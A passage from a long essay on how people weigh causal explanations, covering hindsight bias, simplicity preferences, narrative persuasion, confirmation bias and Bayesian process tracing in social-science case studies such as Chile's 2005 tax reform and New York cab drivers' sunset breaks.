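Hindsight bias may also be partly a side effect of learning. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* set out to replicate a 2023 study in which people learned the true values of some objects, then remembered their earlier guesses about other objects in the same domain as closer to the truth than they had been. The same people also got better at estimating the values of objects they had never seen. Similarly, a historian who has forgotten how uncertain things looked in 1913 may still understand 1914 better than people did at the time.

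Mukharji and Zeckhauser (2019), in *Bound to Happen*, distinguish hindsight bias, which is being too sure of having seen an outcome coming, from what they call explanation bias, which is being too sure of a particular cause. One of their examples is the historian William Appleman Williams, who credited President McKinley with helping to work out a strategy of empire that included taking the Philippines from Spain. McKinley did take them, but the evidence suggests that he was undecided until October 1898.

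They also counted phrases in three American newspapers in the 30 days before and after Donald Trump's election in 2016. Articles mentioning "working-class men", who supposedly favoured Trump, rose from 97 to 182, while articles mentioning "suburban women", who supposedly favoured Hillary Clinton, fell from 87 to 50. Since about 78,000 votes across three states decided the election, the electorate would have been almost the same had Clinton won, yet reporters would probably have explained the result quite differently. But the count is weaker evidence of overconfidence, because reporters had exit polls after the election that they lacked before it, and writing about a group more often isn't the same as being too sure that it decided the result.

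### The appeal of a single root cause

People also favour some explanations over others before looking at any evidence. *What makes an explanation ring true even when it's not?* (Milkman, 2026), an interview with Tania Lombrozo about her book *Why We Ask Why*, gives the example of blurry vision and an upset stomach. One disease might cause both, or a person might be short of sleep and have a stomach bug. Most people prefer the single disease, even when they have information about how common each cause is.

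In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) measured how strongly people prefer simpler explanations. In her simulated diagnoses, participants began to favour two diseases over one only when the pair was about four times as probable. For example, if one patient in 100 has the disease that causes both symptoms, and one in five has each of the other two diseases, independently, then four in 100 have both of the others, four times as many as have the single disease. Lombrozo concluded that people use simplicity to estimate the prior when they lack clear information about probabilities. The preference disappeared when the probabilities clearly favoured the complex explanation.

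Preferring one cause to two is sensible in diagnosis, because most diseases are rare and having two at once is usually rarer than having one. It works much less well for social change. A doctor doesn't know which diseases the patient has, so every extra disease is an extra assumption. But nobody disputes that incomes rose in the country whose burglaries fell, or that televisions became cheap. Both causes were present, so naming only one doesn't reduce the assumptions about what was there. The only question is how much each contributed.

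Lombrozo and a colleague later studied what people mean by a simple explanation. *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* compares counting all the causes in an explanation with counting only the unexplained ones. People preferred explanations with fewer unexplained causes. An author can exploit this preference, perhaps without noticing. The narrative of the thirty-year fall in burglary starts from two unexplained causes, rising incomes and cheap imports. If the author traces both to free trade, the story has only one unexplained cause and becomes more attractive, although it now has two more links that may be false. Participants in the same research who had settled on a simpler but less probable explanation also misremembered the cases they had seen.

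People do not always prefer simpler explanations. Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, argue that people treat simplicity as a sign of high prior probability and complexity as a sign of a good fit to the facts, so the two compete. In their experiments, people preferred simple explanations less strongly for social systems than for physical ones. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a study of 544 adults, found a strong preference for simplicity when the choice was between one and two causes of two separate effects, and a modest one when two causes had to combine to produce a single effect. The preference reversed under another arrangement. Readers may therefore accept a social explanation with many causes, whether or not it is true.

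### Stories chosen for their fit

The economists Joshua Schwartzstein and Adi Sunderam, in *Using Models to Persuade* (2021), worked out how far a storyteller can move an audience that already knows the facts. Everyone agrees on the record, h, and the storyteller supplies only an interpretation. The audience starts with a default interpretation, d. It adopts the storyteller's version, m, if m makes the record at least as probable as d does:

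P(h | m) ≥ P(h | d)

It then updates its beliefs by Bayes's rule, taking m to be correct. For any claim W, that gives:

P(W | h, m) = P(W) × P(h | W, m) / P(h | m)

P(h | W, m) is at most 1. P(h | m) is at least P(h | d), because otherwise the audience would have kept its default. So the audience's belief in W can't rise above P(W) / P(h | d).

Suppose a mayor wants residents to believe that she is competent, which they think is 30 per cent probable. Burglary has halved during her term. By the residents' default interpretation, this had a 50 per cent chance of happening under any mayor, so it doesn't change their belief about her. The most she can raise that belief to is 0.3 / 0.5, or 60 per cent. She can do this by telling them that burglary was certain to halve under a competent mayor and had only a 29 per cent chance of halving under an incompetent one. Under her interpretation, the overall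 probability that burglary would halve is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.29, or about 50 per cent. Residents accept it because it fits the record as well as their default interpretation does.

If the residents had found the fall baffling and given it a probability of 30 per cent or less, she could have persuaded them completely. Storytellers can therefore persuade an audience most when it has no good explanation of its own, which is common after an unexpected revolution or a financial crash.

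The audience mistakenly chooses between interpretations by fit alone. A Bayesian would also ask how plausible the mayor's figure of 29 per cent was independently of the record. She picked it after seeing the record, which is accommodation, and the audience does not adjust for that.

A rival storyteller doesn't necessarily help. Suppose her opponent says that burglary was bound to halve whoever was mayor. Under this story the record had a probability of 1, so no other story can fit better, and the residents return to their original 30 per cent. If she had done a great deal to cut burglary, they would now learn nothing from it. Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that competition between storytellers tends to push people towards stories that make the known facts look inevitable and leave beliefs roughly where they began. The community-spirit theorist, who could explain any pattern of burglary,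 gained no support under Bayes's rule, but would do very well with this audience by saying each time that the result had been certain.

Kai Barron and Tilman Fries tested such persuasion experimentally in *Narrative Persuasion* (2023). Advisers, some with an incentive to mislead, told investors a story explaining a company's record of good and bad years. The stories shifted investors' beliefs, and those that fitted the record better shifted them more. The advisers seemed to expect this, because they tailored their stories to the record. So people reason by fit much as the model assumes, at least about a short series of successes and failures. It is harder to say whether fit matters as much to someone reading a 600-page history.

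### Confirmation bias in induction

Confirmation bias also affects induction, so none of this shows that abduction is worse. The best-known experiment on the bias asked people to find a rule about numbers, not to explain anything. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a rule he had in mind. They could propose other sets of three, and he would tell them whether each obeyed it. They were to announce the rule when they felt sure of it. Many guessed something like "numbers rising by two" and tried sets that fit, such as 8, 10, 12 and 20, 22, 24. Wason said yes each time, and they announced a wrong rule. The actual rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Only six students found it without first announcing a wrong one.

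Wason thought the students in his experiment were failing to look for evidence against their guesses. Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha (1987) disagreed, arguing that the students had used a "positive test strategy", which means checking cases that fit the hypothesis. This strategy can't show that a guess is too narrow, and Wason's rule was so broad that almost every first guess was too narrow. For rare events, however, the same strategy is usually the better one.

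Suppose that 20 of 200 states collapsed in some century, and a historian thinks they were the 20 that had debased their coinage. In fact, only ten of the collapsed states had done so. If the historian checks one of the 20 debasers, there is an even chance that it survived. If the historian checks one of the other 180 states, there is only a one in 18 chance that it collapsed. Checking a state where the hypothesis predicts collapse is therefore nine times as likely to reveal the error, even if the historian is looking for support.

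The strategy fails when the hypothesis is too narrow. An investigator who believes that locks cut burglary only in prosperous towns, and visits only those towns, will never discover that locks work equally well in poor ones. Knowing whether a hypothesis is more likely to be too broad or too narrow protects against this error, but a general resolve to be open-minded does not provide that knowledge.

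Confirmation bias also affects how people judge statistical evidence. Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper (1979) recruited 48 students, half of them in favour of the death penalty and half against. Each student read about two studies of whether it deters murder, one finding that it does and the other that it does not. Both groups found the study that supported their view more convincing, and said that reading the two studies had strengthened their original view.

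The figures in those studies were inductive evidence, and the students mostly did not dispute them. They questioned whether something other than the death penalty had produced them, such as another difference between the states compared. People look harder for rival explanations of results they dislike. The bias thus entered when readers inferred a cause from a frequency, a step that is abductive even in a statistical paper.

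The finding that mixed evidence polarizes people is less secure. Lord and colleagues relied on students' own reports of how their views had changed, which people may not know. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock, in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020), gave people evidence in three large survey experiments, one on the death penalty, and found no sign that unwelcome evidence strengthened the views it contradicted. Most people probably shift their views in the direction the evidence supports, but by less than they should when they dislike the evidence.

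Abduction leaves more room for bias than induction does. A researcher who decides beforehand to count burglaries in 100 towns has few choices left once the count begins. Someone explaining why a single state collapsed chooses the hypotheses, the relevant documents and the likelihoods, and can favour the same explanation each time. If three independent pieces of evidence favour neither of two explanations, but an author judges each piece to be one and a half times as probable under the preferred one, bias alone raises the odds from even to about 3.4 to 1. But researchers can't avoid the problem by giving up abduction, because counting burglaries doesn't show why the state collapsed.

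### Where weighing explanations helped

Igor Douven and Jonah Schupbach (2015) studied how people update their beliefs when the correct probabilities can be calculated. Participants saw two urns, one with 30 black balls and 10 white and the other with 15 black and 25 white. A coin toss decided which to use, and the experimenter drew ten balls from it one at a time. After each draw, participants judged how well each urn explained the balls drawn so far and how probable it was that they came from that urn.

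If the first ball is black, Bayes's rule gives the first urn a probability of two-thirds. Douven and Schupbach found that they could predict participants' probabilities better from the correct probability and the judgements of explanatory merit together than from the correct probability alone. Participants departed from Bayes's rule partly because of explanation. Douven (2016) then scored participants' accuracy and found that those who gave more weight to explanation tended to be more accurate.

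Bayes's rule was exactly right for these urns, but studies going back to the 1960s had found that people usually move their probabilities less than they should when they know the urns' contents. If participants did the same, a person who got carried away by a good explanation may have ended up closer to the correct figure, much as the bonus helped simulated agents who had become too cautious by averaging their opinions.

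The experiment is small, and the urns differ from a historical question in the ways that matter most. The true urn was always one of the two on offer, and each draw was real evidence. In the firefighter study, the evidence was worthless and explaining it did harm. Together, the two experiments suggest that people underreact to sound evidence about a complete list of hypotheses, and that explaining helps them in that case. They also suggest that explaining makes people overconfident when the evidence is bad or the list is incomplete. Someone writing a broad causal narrative usually has at least one of these two problems.

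### Remedies

Telling people to be fair does little to reduce their bias. Fischhoff's review finds that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston repeated the death-penalty experiment with added instructions. Students asked to be as objective as possible were as biased as students given no instructions. The bias largely disappeared among students told to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged a study the same way if the same method had produced the opposite result.

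Anderson, in *Inoculation and counterexplanation debiasing techniques in the perseverance of social theories*, used the firefighter cases again to test two remedies. People either thought about possible relationships before seeing the cases (inoculation) or explained the opposite relationship afterwards (counterexplanation). If supposing a hypothesis makes it more believable, supposing its rival should restore some balance, and counterexplanation does appear to weaken people's belief in a discredited theory. Other psychologists have found that the second explanation need not be the direct opposite of the first, so long as it is plausible. Someone who believes that locks reduced burglary can therefore benefit from explaining carefully how arrests could have reduced it.

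Considering more alternatives doesn't always reduce bias. Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker (2002) asked people to list either two or ten ways the Gurkha war could have ended differently, and those asked for ten showed more hindsight bias. Finding ten was hard, and people apparently took the difficulty as a sign that the actual outcome had been likely all along. A historian who struggles to think of another rival explanation shouldn't conclude from that that the first one is true.

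Intelligence analysts face a similar problem, since they must often explain a single event from scattered reports. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, devised a method for them called analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst lists all the hypotheses and all the evidence, and marks in a table whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis. The analyst then prefers the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most in its favour. This matches Norton's observation that explanations in science mostly win because their rivals fail.

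However, the table can mislead an analyst who records only whether each fact is consistent with each explanation. For example, three independent facts might each have a probability of 0.6 if locks cut burglary and 0.2 if arrests did. All three are consistent with both explanations, so the table shows a tie, but the combined likelihood ratio is 27 to 1 in favour of locks. In social explanation, few facts contradict a hypothesis outright, and most useful evidence is only more probable under one hypothesis than another.

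Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the analysis of competing hypotheses or not, on a task whose correct probabilities the researchers could calculate. The analysts trained in the method didn't follow all of its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made judgements less consistent and less accurate. A companion paper by Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Dhami (2018) found that the untrained analysts were slightly more accurate. It also found that adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 per cent, then averaging them across analysts, reduced the average error by 61 per cent.

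Fifty analysts are too few to rule out a modest benefit. The task also supplied the hypotheses, so it could not show whether the method helps people think of ones they would have missed, which may be its main value for anyone worried about a bad lot. Still, intelligence agencies had taught the method for years because it seemed plausible, when they should have been as sceptical of it as of any other appealing explanation.

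A remedy aimed more directly at historians is to commit to an expectation before reading the evidence. Fischhoff's review suggests that reconstructing how things looked at the time might reduce hindsight bias. *Predicting the Past* (Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes that historians publish their predictions, with reasons and levels of confidence, before opening an archive or conducting interviews. The paper does not test whether this makes historians less biased, but the practice does prevent two of the errors in these experiments. A historian who writes down what the files would contain if a favoured explanation were true, and what they would contain if its rival were, has to suppose each explanation true and cannot later misremember having expected whatever turned up.

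## Case studies: how social scientists generate and rank explanations

Much of what people believe about why states fail or governments change course comes from studies of a single country or decision. Social scientists have argued since the 1990s about how to do such case studies well, especially whether the studies should imitate induction or rely openly on abduction.

In *Designing Social Inquiry* (1994), the political scientists Gary King, Robert Keohane and Sidney Verba advised researchers who study a few cases to reason as statisticians do. They defined a causal effect as the difference between the outcome with the supposed cause and the outcome without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes in the same case, so they advised researchers to collect more observations and estimate the effect from those. Someone studying burglary in one town could compare different streets, different months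 or neighbouring towns.

They also held that anyone who narrows a theory to fit the facts must collect new data to test the narrower version. Suppose burglary fell in eight of ten towns that fitted locks, and the other two were ports. A researcher might infer that locks don't reduce burglary in ports, but by this rule would have to test that claim with data from other towns.

The sociologist Charles Ragin objected that history often supplies only a handful of relevant cases. Even with more cases, multiplying observations would only help researchers measure the effect of a cause that somebody has already thought of.

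### Learning from surprises

Timmermans and Tavory (2012), in *Theory Construction in Qualitative Research*, criticize grounded theory, a method that Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss introduced in 1967 and that spread through sociology, nursing and management research. Glaser and Strauss told researchers to ignore the existing literature at first and let a theory emerge from their interviews and field notes. They also wanted researchers to have "theoretical sensitivity", which comes from knowing many theories. Timmermans and Tavory think this advice contradicts itself and that the method has produced few new theories. They argue that induction sorts observations into categories the researcher already has but can't supply those categories.

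Timmermans and Tavory recommend that researchers learn many theories without committing to one, so that they can recognise a finding that none of those theories explains. Peirce thought that people guess well because they have an instinct for the truth, much as chicks know from birth which grains to peck. Timmermans and Tavory instead attribute good guesses to training and social position. If they are right, the problem of the bad lot is partly a problem of education, because the explanations that occur to researchers depend on what they have read and whom they have met.

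Heckman and Singer argue in *Abducting Economics* (2016) that economists have no agreed way to respond to surprises. Standard statistical tests assume that the hypothesis did not come from the data, and researchers who must list all their models in advance can't learn from a result nobody expected. Heckman and Singer compare a good empirical researcher to a detective, who combines clues of varying reliability and says openly how much each one counts.

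One of their examples is the 1979 anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Anthrax occurs naturally in soil and cattle, but armies can also turn it into a weapon. Investigators combined information about local anthrax with newspaper accounts, death records, witness reports, weather data and images from flights over the city. Weather data can help distinguish the explanations, because spores released into the air infect people downwind, whereas infected cattle endanger the people who handle them. The investigators concluded that the Soviet Union had broken the biological weapons convention, and Boris Yeltsin later admitted it.

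### Cab drivers who stopped at sunset

Brandt and Timmermans (2021), in *Abductive Logic of Inquiry for Quantitative Research in the Digital Age*, describe in unusual detail how a surprise led to a hypothesis. They started from a dispute among economists about when New York cab drivers, who can partly choose their own hours, stop work. Colin Camerer and colleagues had concluded in 1997 that drivers go home once they have earned a target amount for the day. Henry Farber found errors in that analysis and concluded that drivers stop based on how many hours they have worked. Both sides treated long gaps between passengers as lunch or leisure.

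Brandt and Timmermans had records of every yellow-cab trip in 2013, with times and places but no information about the drivers' lives. They plotted each driver's year, with a row for each day and a line for each trip, and examined more than 100 of these plots. One driver worked from early morning until late afternoon with a short mid-morning break, as either side in the dispute might have expected. Another made no trips for weeks or months at a time. Existing research could explain that too, since some drivers return to their home countries for part of the year.

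A third driver worked nights and had a gap in the early evening. The gap followed the sunset, moving later until midsummer and then earlier again. No theory of working hours included sunset as a factor.

To find out how common this was, they took 23,410 drivers with more than $30,000 in fares and looked at the days on which each had passengers both before and after sunset. They counted a driver as a sunset observer if he or she had at least 20 such days and an empty cab at sunset on at least 70 per cent of them. This gave 979 drivers, or 4.18 per cent. They hypothesized that these drivers stopped for the Muslim sunset prayer. In 2000, 84 per cent of the city's cab drivers were immigrants, and the most common countries of origin were Pakistan and Bangladesh, with 14 per cent each.

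So far the inference follows Peirce's schema, since gaps at sunset would be a matter of course if the drivers were praying. But drivers might also eat at a regular hour, or passengers might be scarce in the early evening. Brandt and Timmermans therefore counted regular gaps at other times. More than 6 per cent of drivers regularly had no passenger at 10:30 in the morning, so a regular gap alone is weak evidence of prayer. Comparing fixed times with times that shift with the seasons, as sunset does, is a better test. A meal or a daily lull comes at about the same time all year, so a fixed time should match it better. In the morning, the fixed time did match more drivers than a curve with the shape of the sunset times. In the evening, sunset matched more drivers, with 4.18 per cent regularly empty then and about 1 per cent at 6:45.

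The 979 drivers counted probably include many who were not praying. A sunset curve shifted to the afternoon, where it has no religious meaning, still matched just under 2 per cent of drivers. If 1 to 2 per cent of drivers match by chance, a quarter to a half of the 979 may have been counted by accident.

Many drivers also took much longer breaks that summer, when Ramadan ran from 8 July to 7 August. This counts against a rival explanation that comparing fixed and moving times can't exclude, that drivers stop because the low sun is in their eyes. Glare would follow the sunset but would not lengthen the breaks during Ramadan. Because Ramadan starts about 11 days earlier each year, researchers could test this again with trip records from another year. Brandt and Timmermans treat the hypothesis as provisional, and suggest interviewing drivers and looking for cabs parked at mosques.

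Other researchers have already checked a surprising finding against new data. Friedman, Laurison and Miles noticed in 2015 that pay within the same British occupations varied with people's class background. Their survey was huge because anyone could fill it in online, but this also made it unrepresentative of the population. Laurison and Friedman then found the same pattern in the Labour Force Survey, which is representative. People from lower social classes who entered high-status occupations earned less than colleagues from higher classes.

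### Four tests for a single case

Brandt and Timmermans could compare thousands of drivers, but someone explaining one government's decision has only documents and witnesses. They usually rely on process tracing, which tests causal explanations of a single case against detailed evidence of how events unfolded. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera's 1997 guide popularised four such tests. The tests differ in how probable the evidence is under the favoured explanation and under its rival, so each can be expressed as two likelihood ratios, one for finding the evidence and one for looking properly and not finding it.

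The burglary case can illustrate all four. The probabilities below are invented.

| Test | Evidence | Probability if locks caused most of the fall | Probability if arrests did | Ratio for locks if found | Ratio for locks if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Most residents credit the locks | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Hoop | Burglary fell only after the fitters started work | 0.95 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
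| Smoking gun | A burglar tells police that the new doors made him give up | 0.2 | 0.01 | 20 | 0.81 |
| Doubly decisive | Burglars tried as many doors as before in the refitted streets, but most attempts failed | 0.9 | 0.01 | 90 | 0.1 |

An explanation must pass a hoop test to stay plausible, but passing adds little support. If burglary had fallen before the fitters arrived, the lock explanation would be much less plausible. A burglar's confession would be a smoking gun. It would be strong evidence, but its absence hardly matters because burglars seldom explain themselves to the police. Straws in the wind are weak individually, but six independent ones, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would together favour locks by about 11 to 1.

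The political scientist Tasha Fairfield and the physicist Andrew Charman would drop the names of the four process-tracing tests. In *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (2017), they argue that the strength of evidence is a matter of degree, so researchers should estimate the likelihoods directly. They cite a published example of a "smoking gun" that has a probability of 0.2 under one explanation and 0.05 under its rival, a ratio of only 4. They think decisive evidence has a ratio of about 1,000.

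### Why the Chilean right gave up a tax break

Fairfield and Charman tried out their method on Fairfield's research into how unequal democracies tax the rich. In 2005 Chile abolished a tax benefit for shareholders in the richest 0.5 per cent of the population. The right-wing opposition held a majority in the senate and had always defended the benefit. During that year's presidential campaign its candidate, Joaquín Lavín, blamed the government for inequality. President Ricardo Lagos replied by challenging the right to help abolish the benefit at once, and the right did so.

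Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis in Qualitative Case Research*, compare four explanations for why Chile's right accepted the end of a tax benefit for wealthy shareholders. Fairfield's own is that President Lagos's appeal to fairness, in a close race where inequality had become a major issue, made the right afraid of losing votes. The institutional explanation is that Chile's stable party system encourages compromise. The core-constituency explanation is that the right's wealthy supporters no longer cared much about the benefit, because a 1998 reform had closed it to newcomers and the eligible shares were dwindling. The median-voter explanation is that parties competing for votes adopt the tax policy the typical voter prefers, with or without an appeal from the president.

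For each piece of evidence, they estimated its probability under the explanation that fitted it best, then judged how many times less probable it was under each of the others. They expressed each ratio in decibels (ten times its base-10 logarithm) so that the weights could be added together. Three decibels is a ratio of about 2, ten is 10, and thirty is 1,000. The table gives the weight of evidence for Fairfield's explanation over each rival.

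| Evidence | Against institutions | Against core constituency | Against median voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments had considered abolishing the benefit several times since 1990 but gave up because the right resisted | 30 | 3 | 30 |
| Lagos and a finance official said the exchange with Lavín forced the right to agree | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| After 2001 the government tried and failed to get business to accept abolition | 26 | 30 | 26 |
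| A technical adviser to the right said its legislators feared losing votes | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| A newspaper close to the right reported that Lavín's advisers saw the bill as a trap | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| A deputy on the right said it gave way to protect its candidate | 30 | 30 | 29 |
| Total | 156 | 133 | 115 |

Lagos's own account gets little weight because it flatters his government, so he might have told it even if it were false. The deputy had no such reason to admit that the opposition had backed something it disliked. Fairfield and Charman put the probability of such a frank remark at only 5 per cent even if Fairfield's explanation is right, but at 0.005 per cent if institutions explain the vote. The adviser's report is not evidence against the median-voter explanation, since legislators would fear losing votes under that explanation too.

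When Fairfield first analysed the case with the four tests, she took the government's account as strong support and the record of earlier failures as weak support. Comparing specific rival explanations reversed that ranking. The long record of failures is weak evidence if the only alternative is "the appeal had no effect", but it is very hard to reconcile with the claim that stable institutions produce compromise, because the same institutions were in place when the earlier attempts failed.

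Even the smallest total, 115 decibels, is a ratio of about 300 billion to 1. Fairfield and Charman also imagined a sceptic who starts out thinking Fairfield's explanation 100,000 times less probable than each rival. This lowers each total by 50 decibels, but the sceptic still ends up favouring Fairfield's explanation over the median-voter explanation by about 3 million to 1.

The conclusion is less secure if the ratios are too generous. When Fairfield and Charman cut nearly all of them fifty-fold, the total evidence against the median-voter explanation drops to about 40 decibels, and the same sceptic would still prefer that explanation by roughly nine to one. Fairfield and Charman answer that a reader would need unreasonable confidence in the median-voter explanation to still prefer it, and they cite research showing that Chile's right had won poor people's votes while defending the rich.

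Dependence between witnesses seems a bigger danger. Four of the six pieces of evidence are statements by politicians and advisers about why the right gave way, and these people read the same newspapers and talked to one another. Fairfield and Charman considered this and judged the effect small. But suppose there was one chance in a hundred that Chile's political class believed the story of the trap although it was false, and would then have made the same remarks as if it were true. The four statements together then can't have a likelihood ratio above 100, which is 20 decibels, while the table gives them 100 decibels. The total against the core-constituency explanation falls from 133 decibels to 53. A reader who began with equal odds would still be convinced, but the sceptic would be left at odds of two to one.

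The analysis also assumes that only one of the four explanations can be true. Fairfield and Charman acknowledge that the shrinking value of the benefit and Lagos's appeal might have worked together. The right might have fought on in 2005 if its supporters had still had a great deal to lose. Most of the statements in the table would be about as probable under that combined explanation as under Fairfield's, so they are weak evidence of how much the appeal achieved alone.

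### A murder, and a dispute about the numbers

In a 2021 critique of Bayesian process tracing, the political scientist Sherry Zaks argued that real explanations are seldom mutually exclusive, that researchers have no sound basis for the probabilities they assign, and that the number of comparisons becomes unmanageable as explanations are added. Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021) replied in *Understanding Bayesianism* that she had misunderstood the method. Both sides used the same murder as an example.

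A murder with two suspects, Adam and Bertrand, calls for three hypotheses: Adam acted alone, Bertrand acted alone, or they colluded. In the third case, Bertrand may have lured the victim to the scene for Adam to kill. The collusion hypothesis involves both men, but it can't be true if either acted alone. Bennett (2022), in *A Seminal Achievement*, uses this distinction to answer the objection about exclusivity. Hypotheses can share causes and still exclude one another if they differ on how the causes combined. For example, a car may fail to start because of a fouled spark plug, a clogged fuel line or a partial fault in both, and only one of these descriptions can be right.

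Zaks worked through the murder with three clues. A witness saw Adam's car near the scene. A receipt placed Bertrand at a distant restaurant that evening. A voicemail from Bertrand asked the victim to drop off documents near the scene. She gave the clues these probabilities:

| Clue | Adam alone | Bertrand alone | Collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam's car | 0.65 | 0.1 | 0.65 |
| Restaurant receipt | 0.14 | 0.005 | 0.14 |
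| Voicemail | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

If the priors are equal, multiplying the ratios in each column shows that collusion is 12 times as probable as Adam alone, and Adam alone is 91 times as probable as Bertrand alone. Collusion is therefore 12 × 91, or 1,092, times as probable as Bertrand alone, with no need to compare those two directly. This answers the objection about the number of comparisons, because each new hypothesis needs only one new ratio for each piece of evidence. Bennett compares the method to weighing groceries. Anyone who knows how many peanuts balance a watermelon and how many balance a cantaloupe can work out how the melons compare.

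Her objection to the probabilities themselves is harder to answer. A careful murderer could have lent a friend the credit card that produced the receipt. And if Bertrand regularly sent the victim on this errand, the voicemail would be unsurprising even if Adam acted alone. Raising its probability under that hypothesis from 0.05 to 0.5 reduces the ratio for collusion over Adam alone from 12 to 1.2. The conclusion therefore depends on whether the errand was routine, which the clues don't show.

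Zaks took such doubts as reasons for caution, but they also show how the arithmetic is useful. It made clear how much depended on the errands, so the investigator would know to find out about them. A verbal account, such as "the voicemail points to Bertrand's involvement", would not have made this so obvious. The exercise left Zaks more sceptical of the verbal version of the method, because she could not see how to weigh several clues in words and keep track of the result.

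Fairfield and Charman concede that putting numbers on vague judgements "may simply disguise that ambiguity with false precision". Their own work on Chile is an example. Probability theory requires the same result whatever order the evidence comes in, so they redid the analysis in a different order. At first, the likelihoods of the whole body of evidence differed by several powers of ten for some explanations, and they revised their figures until the two versions matched. The match shows that the final numbers are consistent, which is useful, but not that they are right. The appendix containing the analysis was also longer than Fairfield's original article, which covered three other cases as well.

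They therefore expect the numbers to be most useful when scholars disagree, because each side can see whether the dispute is about the priors, a witness's honesty or the meaning of a document. Alan Jacobs, writing in the same symposium as Bennett, would go further and derive the likelihoods from an explicit causal model. Fairfield and Charman think this only moves the guesswork deeper into the model. Jacobs answers that the model at least lets readers criticise the guesses and requires them to be consistent with one another.

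Jacobs also doubts that Fairfield and Charman's method can extend a conclusion from one case to others. They reanalysed Dan Slater's research on why people mobilise for democracy under authoritarian governments in Southeast Asia. Evidence from the Philippines and Vietnam strongly favoured Slater's explanation, which stresses the role of religious and other communal leaders, over explanations based on economic decline and stolen elections. Because they had framed the hypotheses as claims about the whole region, the evidence counted equally for Thailand and Malaysia. Jacobs points out that the calculation would have been the same if they had framed the hypotheses as claims about every autocracy in the world. How far a finding extends depends on how similar the cases are, which has to be judged by induction.

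### May evidence support the idea it suggested?

King, Keohane and Verba required new data to test a revised theory, and Heckman and Singer advise economists to test provisional models on fresh data, preferably of a different kind. Fairfield and Charman (2018) disagree in *The Bayesian Foundations of Iterative Research in Qualitative Social Science*, arguing that evidence that suggested a hypothesis can also support it, because the hypothesis's probability does not depend on when someone proposed it. Two scholars with the same information would be irrational to reach different conclusions merely because one thought of the hypothesis before seeing a document and the other after.

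One example is the weakness of the Peruvian state. Peru faced military threats after independence but never built an effective administration, which counts heavily against the theory that states grow strong because they must prepare for war. It lived largely on mineral exports, which fits the theory that mineral wealth removes the need to collect taxes. A researcher then learns that when Chile invaded in the 1880s, Peru's landowners feared the semi-servile peasants they depended on more than they feared the Chileans. Some collaborated with the invaders because the general who was still resisting had armed peasant guerrillas, and the mayor of Lima hoped for a quick occupation.

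The political scientist Marcus Kurtz proposed that landowners who relied on forced labour resisted a strong central state because they feared losing control of their workers. The landowners' behaviour is far more probable under this explanation than under either rival, and Fairfield and Charman count it as strong support, although it may also have inspired the idea.

Explanations tailored to the facts may overfit them, but Fairfield and Charman reply that such explanations already have a lower prior probability. Suppose a stranger at a party shuffles a pack of cards and you draw the six of spades. The draw was certain if the stranger is a magician whose trick pack forces that card, and it had a probability of 1 in 52 if the pack is ordinary. But before the draw you had no reason to expect a trick pack to force that card rather than any of the other 51, so the theory of a forced six of spades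 gets only 1/52 of the prior probability you gave to a trick pack. The two factors cancel, so the draw leaves the odds on a trick pack unchanged. If you put the card back and draw the six of spades again after another shuffle, those odds rise 52-fold.

Nobody knows how many explanations a researcher might have proposed if the Peruvian records had been different, so the penalty for fitting an explanation to them can't be calculated as it can for a card trick with 52 possible versions. Fairfield and Charman suggest either no penalty or a moderate one for Kurtz's explanation, because it relies on one structural cause, as its rivals do, and because social scientists had long used forced labour to explain other political outcomes. That seems fair here, but the size of the penalty can decide the result. Suppose the mineral exports favour the mineral theory over Kurtz's by 3 to 1, and the landowners'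 behaviour favours Kurtz's by 100 to 1. If his explanation starts five times less probable than the mineral theory, it ends nearly seven times more probable. If it starts a hundred times less probable, the mineral theory remains ahead by 3 to 1.

Fairfield and Charman see little use in making researchers record when they had each idea, because dishonest scholars can evade such rules and honest ones can't foresee everything the evidence may contain. For example, a researcher might predict that cabinet minutes will mention Keynes if Keynesian economics motivated a tax cut. If the minutes mention him in a string of derisive jokes, the prediction has come true, but the evidence counts against the hypothesis.

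Fairfield and Charman's argument about the two scholars holds only if both know everything relevant. Readers of a published case study usually don't, because they cannot see the explanations the author tried and dropped or the documents the author didn't use. Readers should be less confident in an explanation if the author tested twenty before finding one that fitted, but usually only the author knows this. Fairfield and Charman rely on authors' professional honesty to make up for this, and ask them to discuss openly the evidence that fits their conclusions worst.

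New evidence is therefore valuable even though old evidence counts. Suppose that Peruvian records Kurtz had not consulted also favoured his explanation over the mineral theory by 100 to 1. With the moderate penalty, the odds would rise from nearly 7 to 1 to nearly 700 to 1. With the severe penalty, they would shift from 3 to 1 against his explanation to 33 to 1 in its favour. Readers who disagreed about the penalty could then still agree that his explanation of the Peruvian case was more likely than the mineral theory.

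## Statistical evidence in two disputes: the fall in American crime, and phones and teenage distress

Kurtz could test his explanation of Peru's weak state only against the records of a few countries. People who explain crime or teenage unhappiness have figures for fifty American states, dozens of countries and several decades, so they can test many of their causal links by induction. Public arguments about the results often confuse two questions: whether the supposed cause has any effect, and how much of the national change it produced. Answering the second takes more information:

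share of the change = (effect of one unit of the cause × change in the cause) / total change in the outcome

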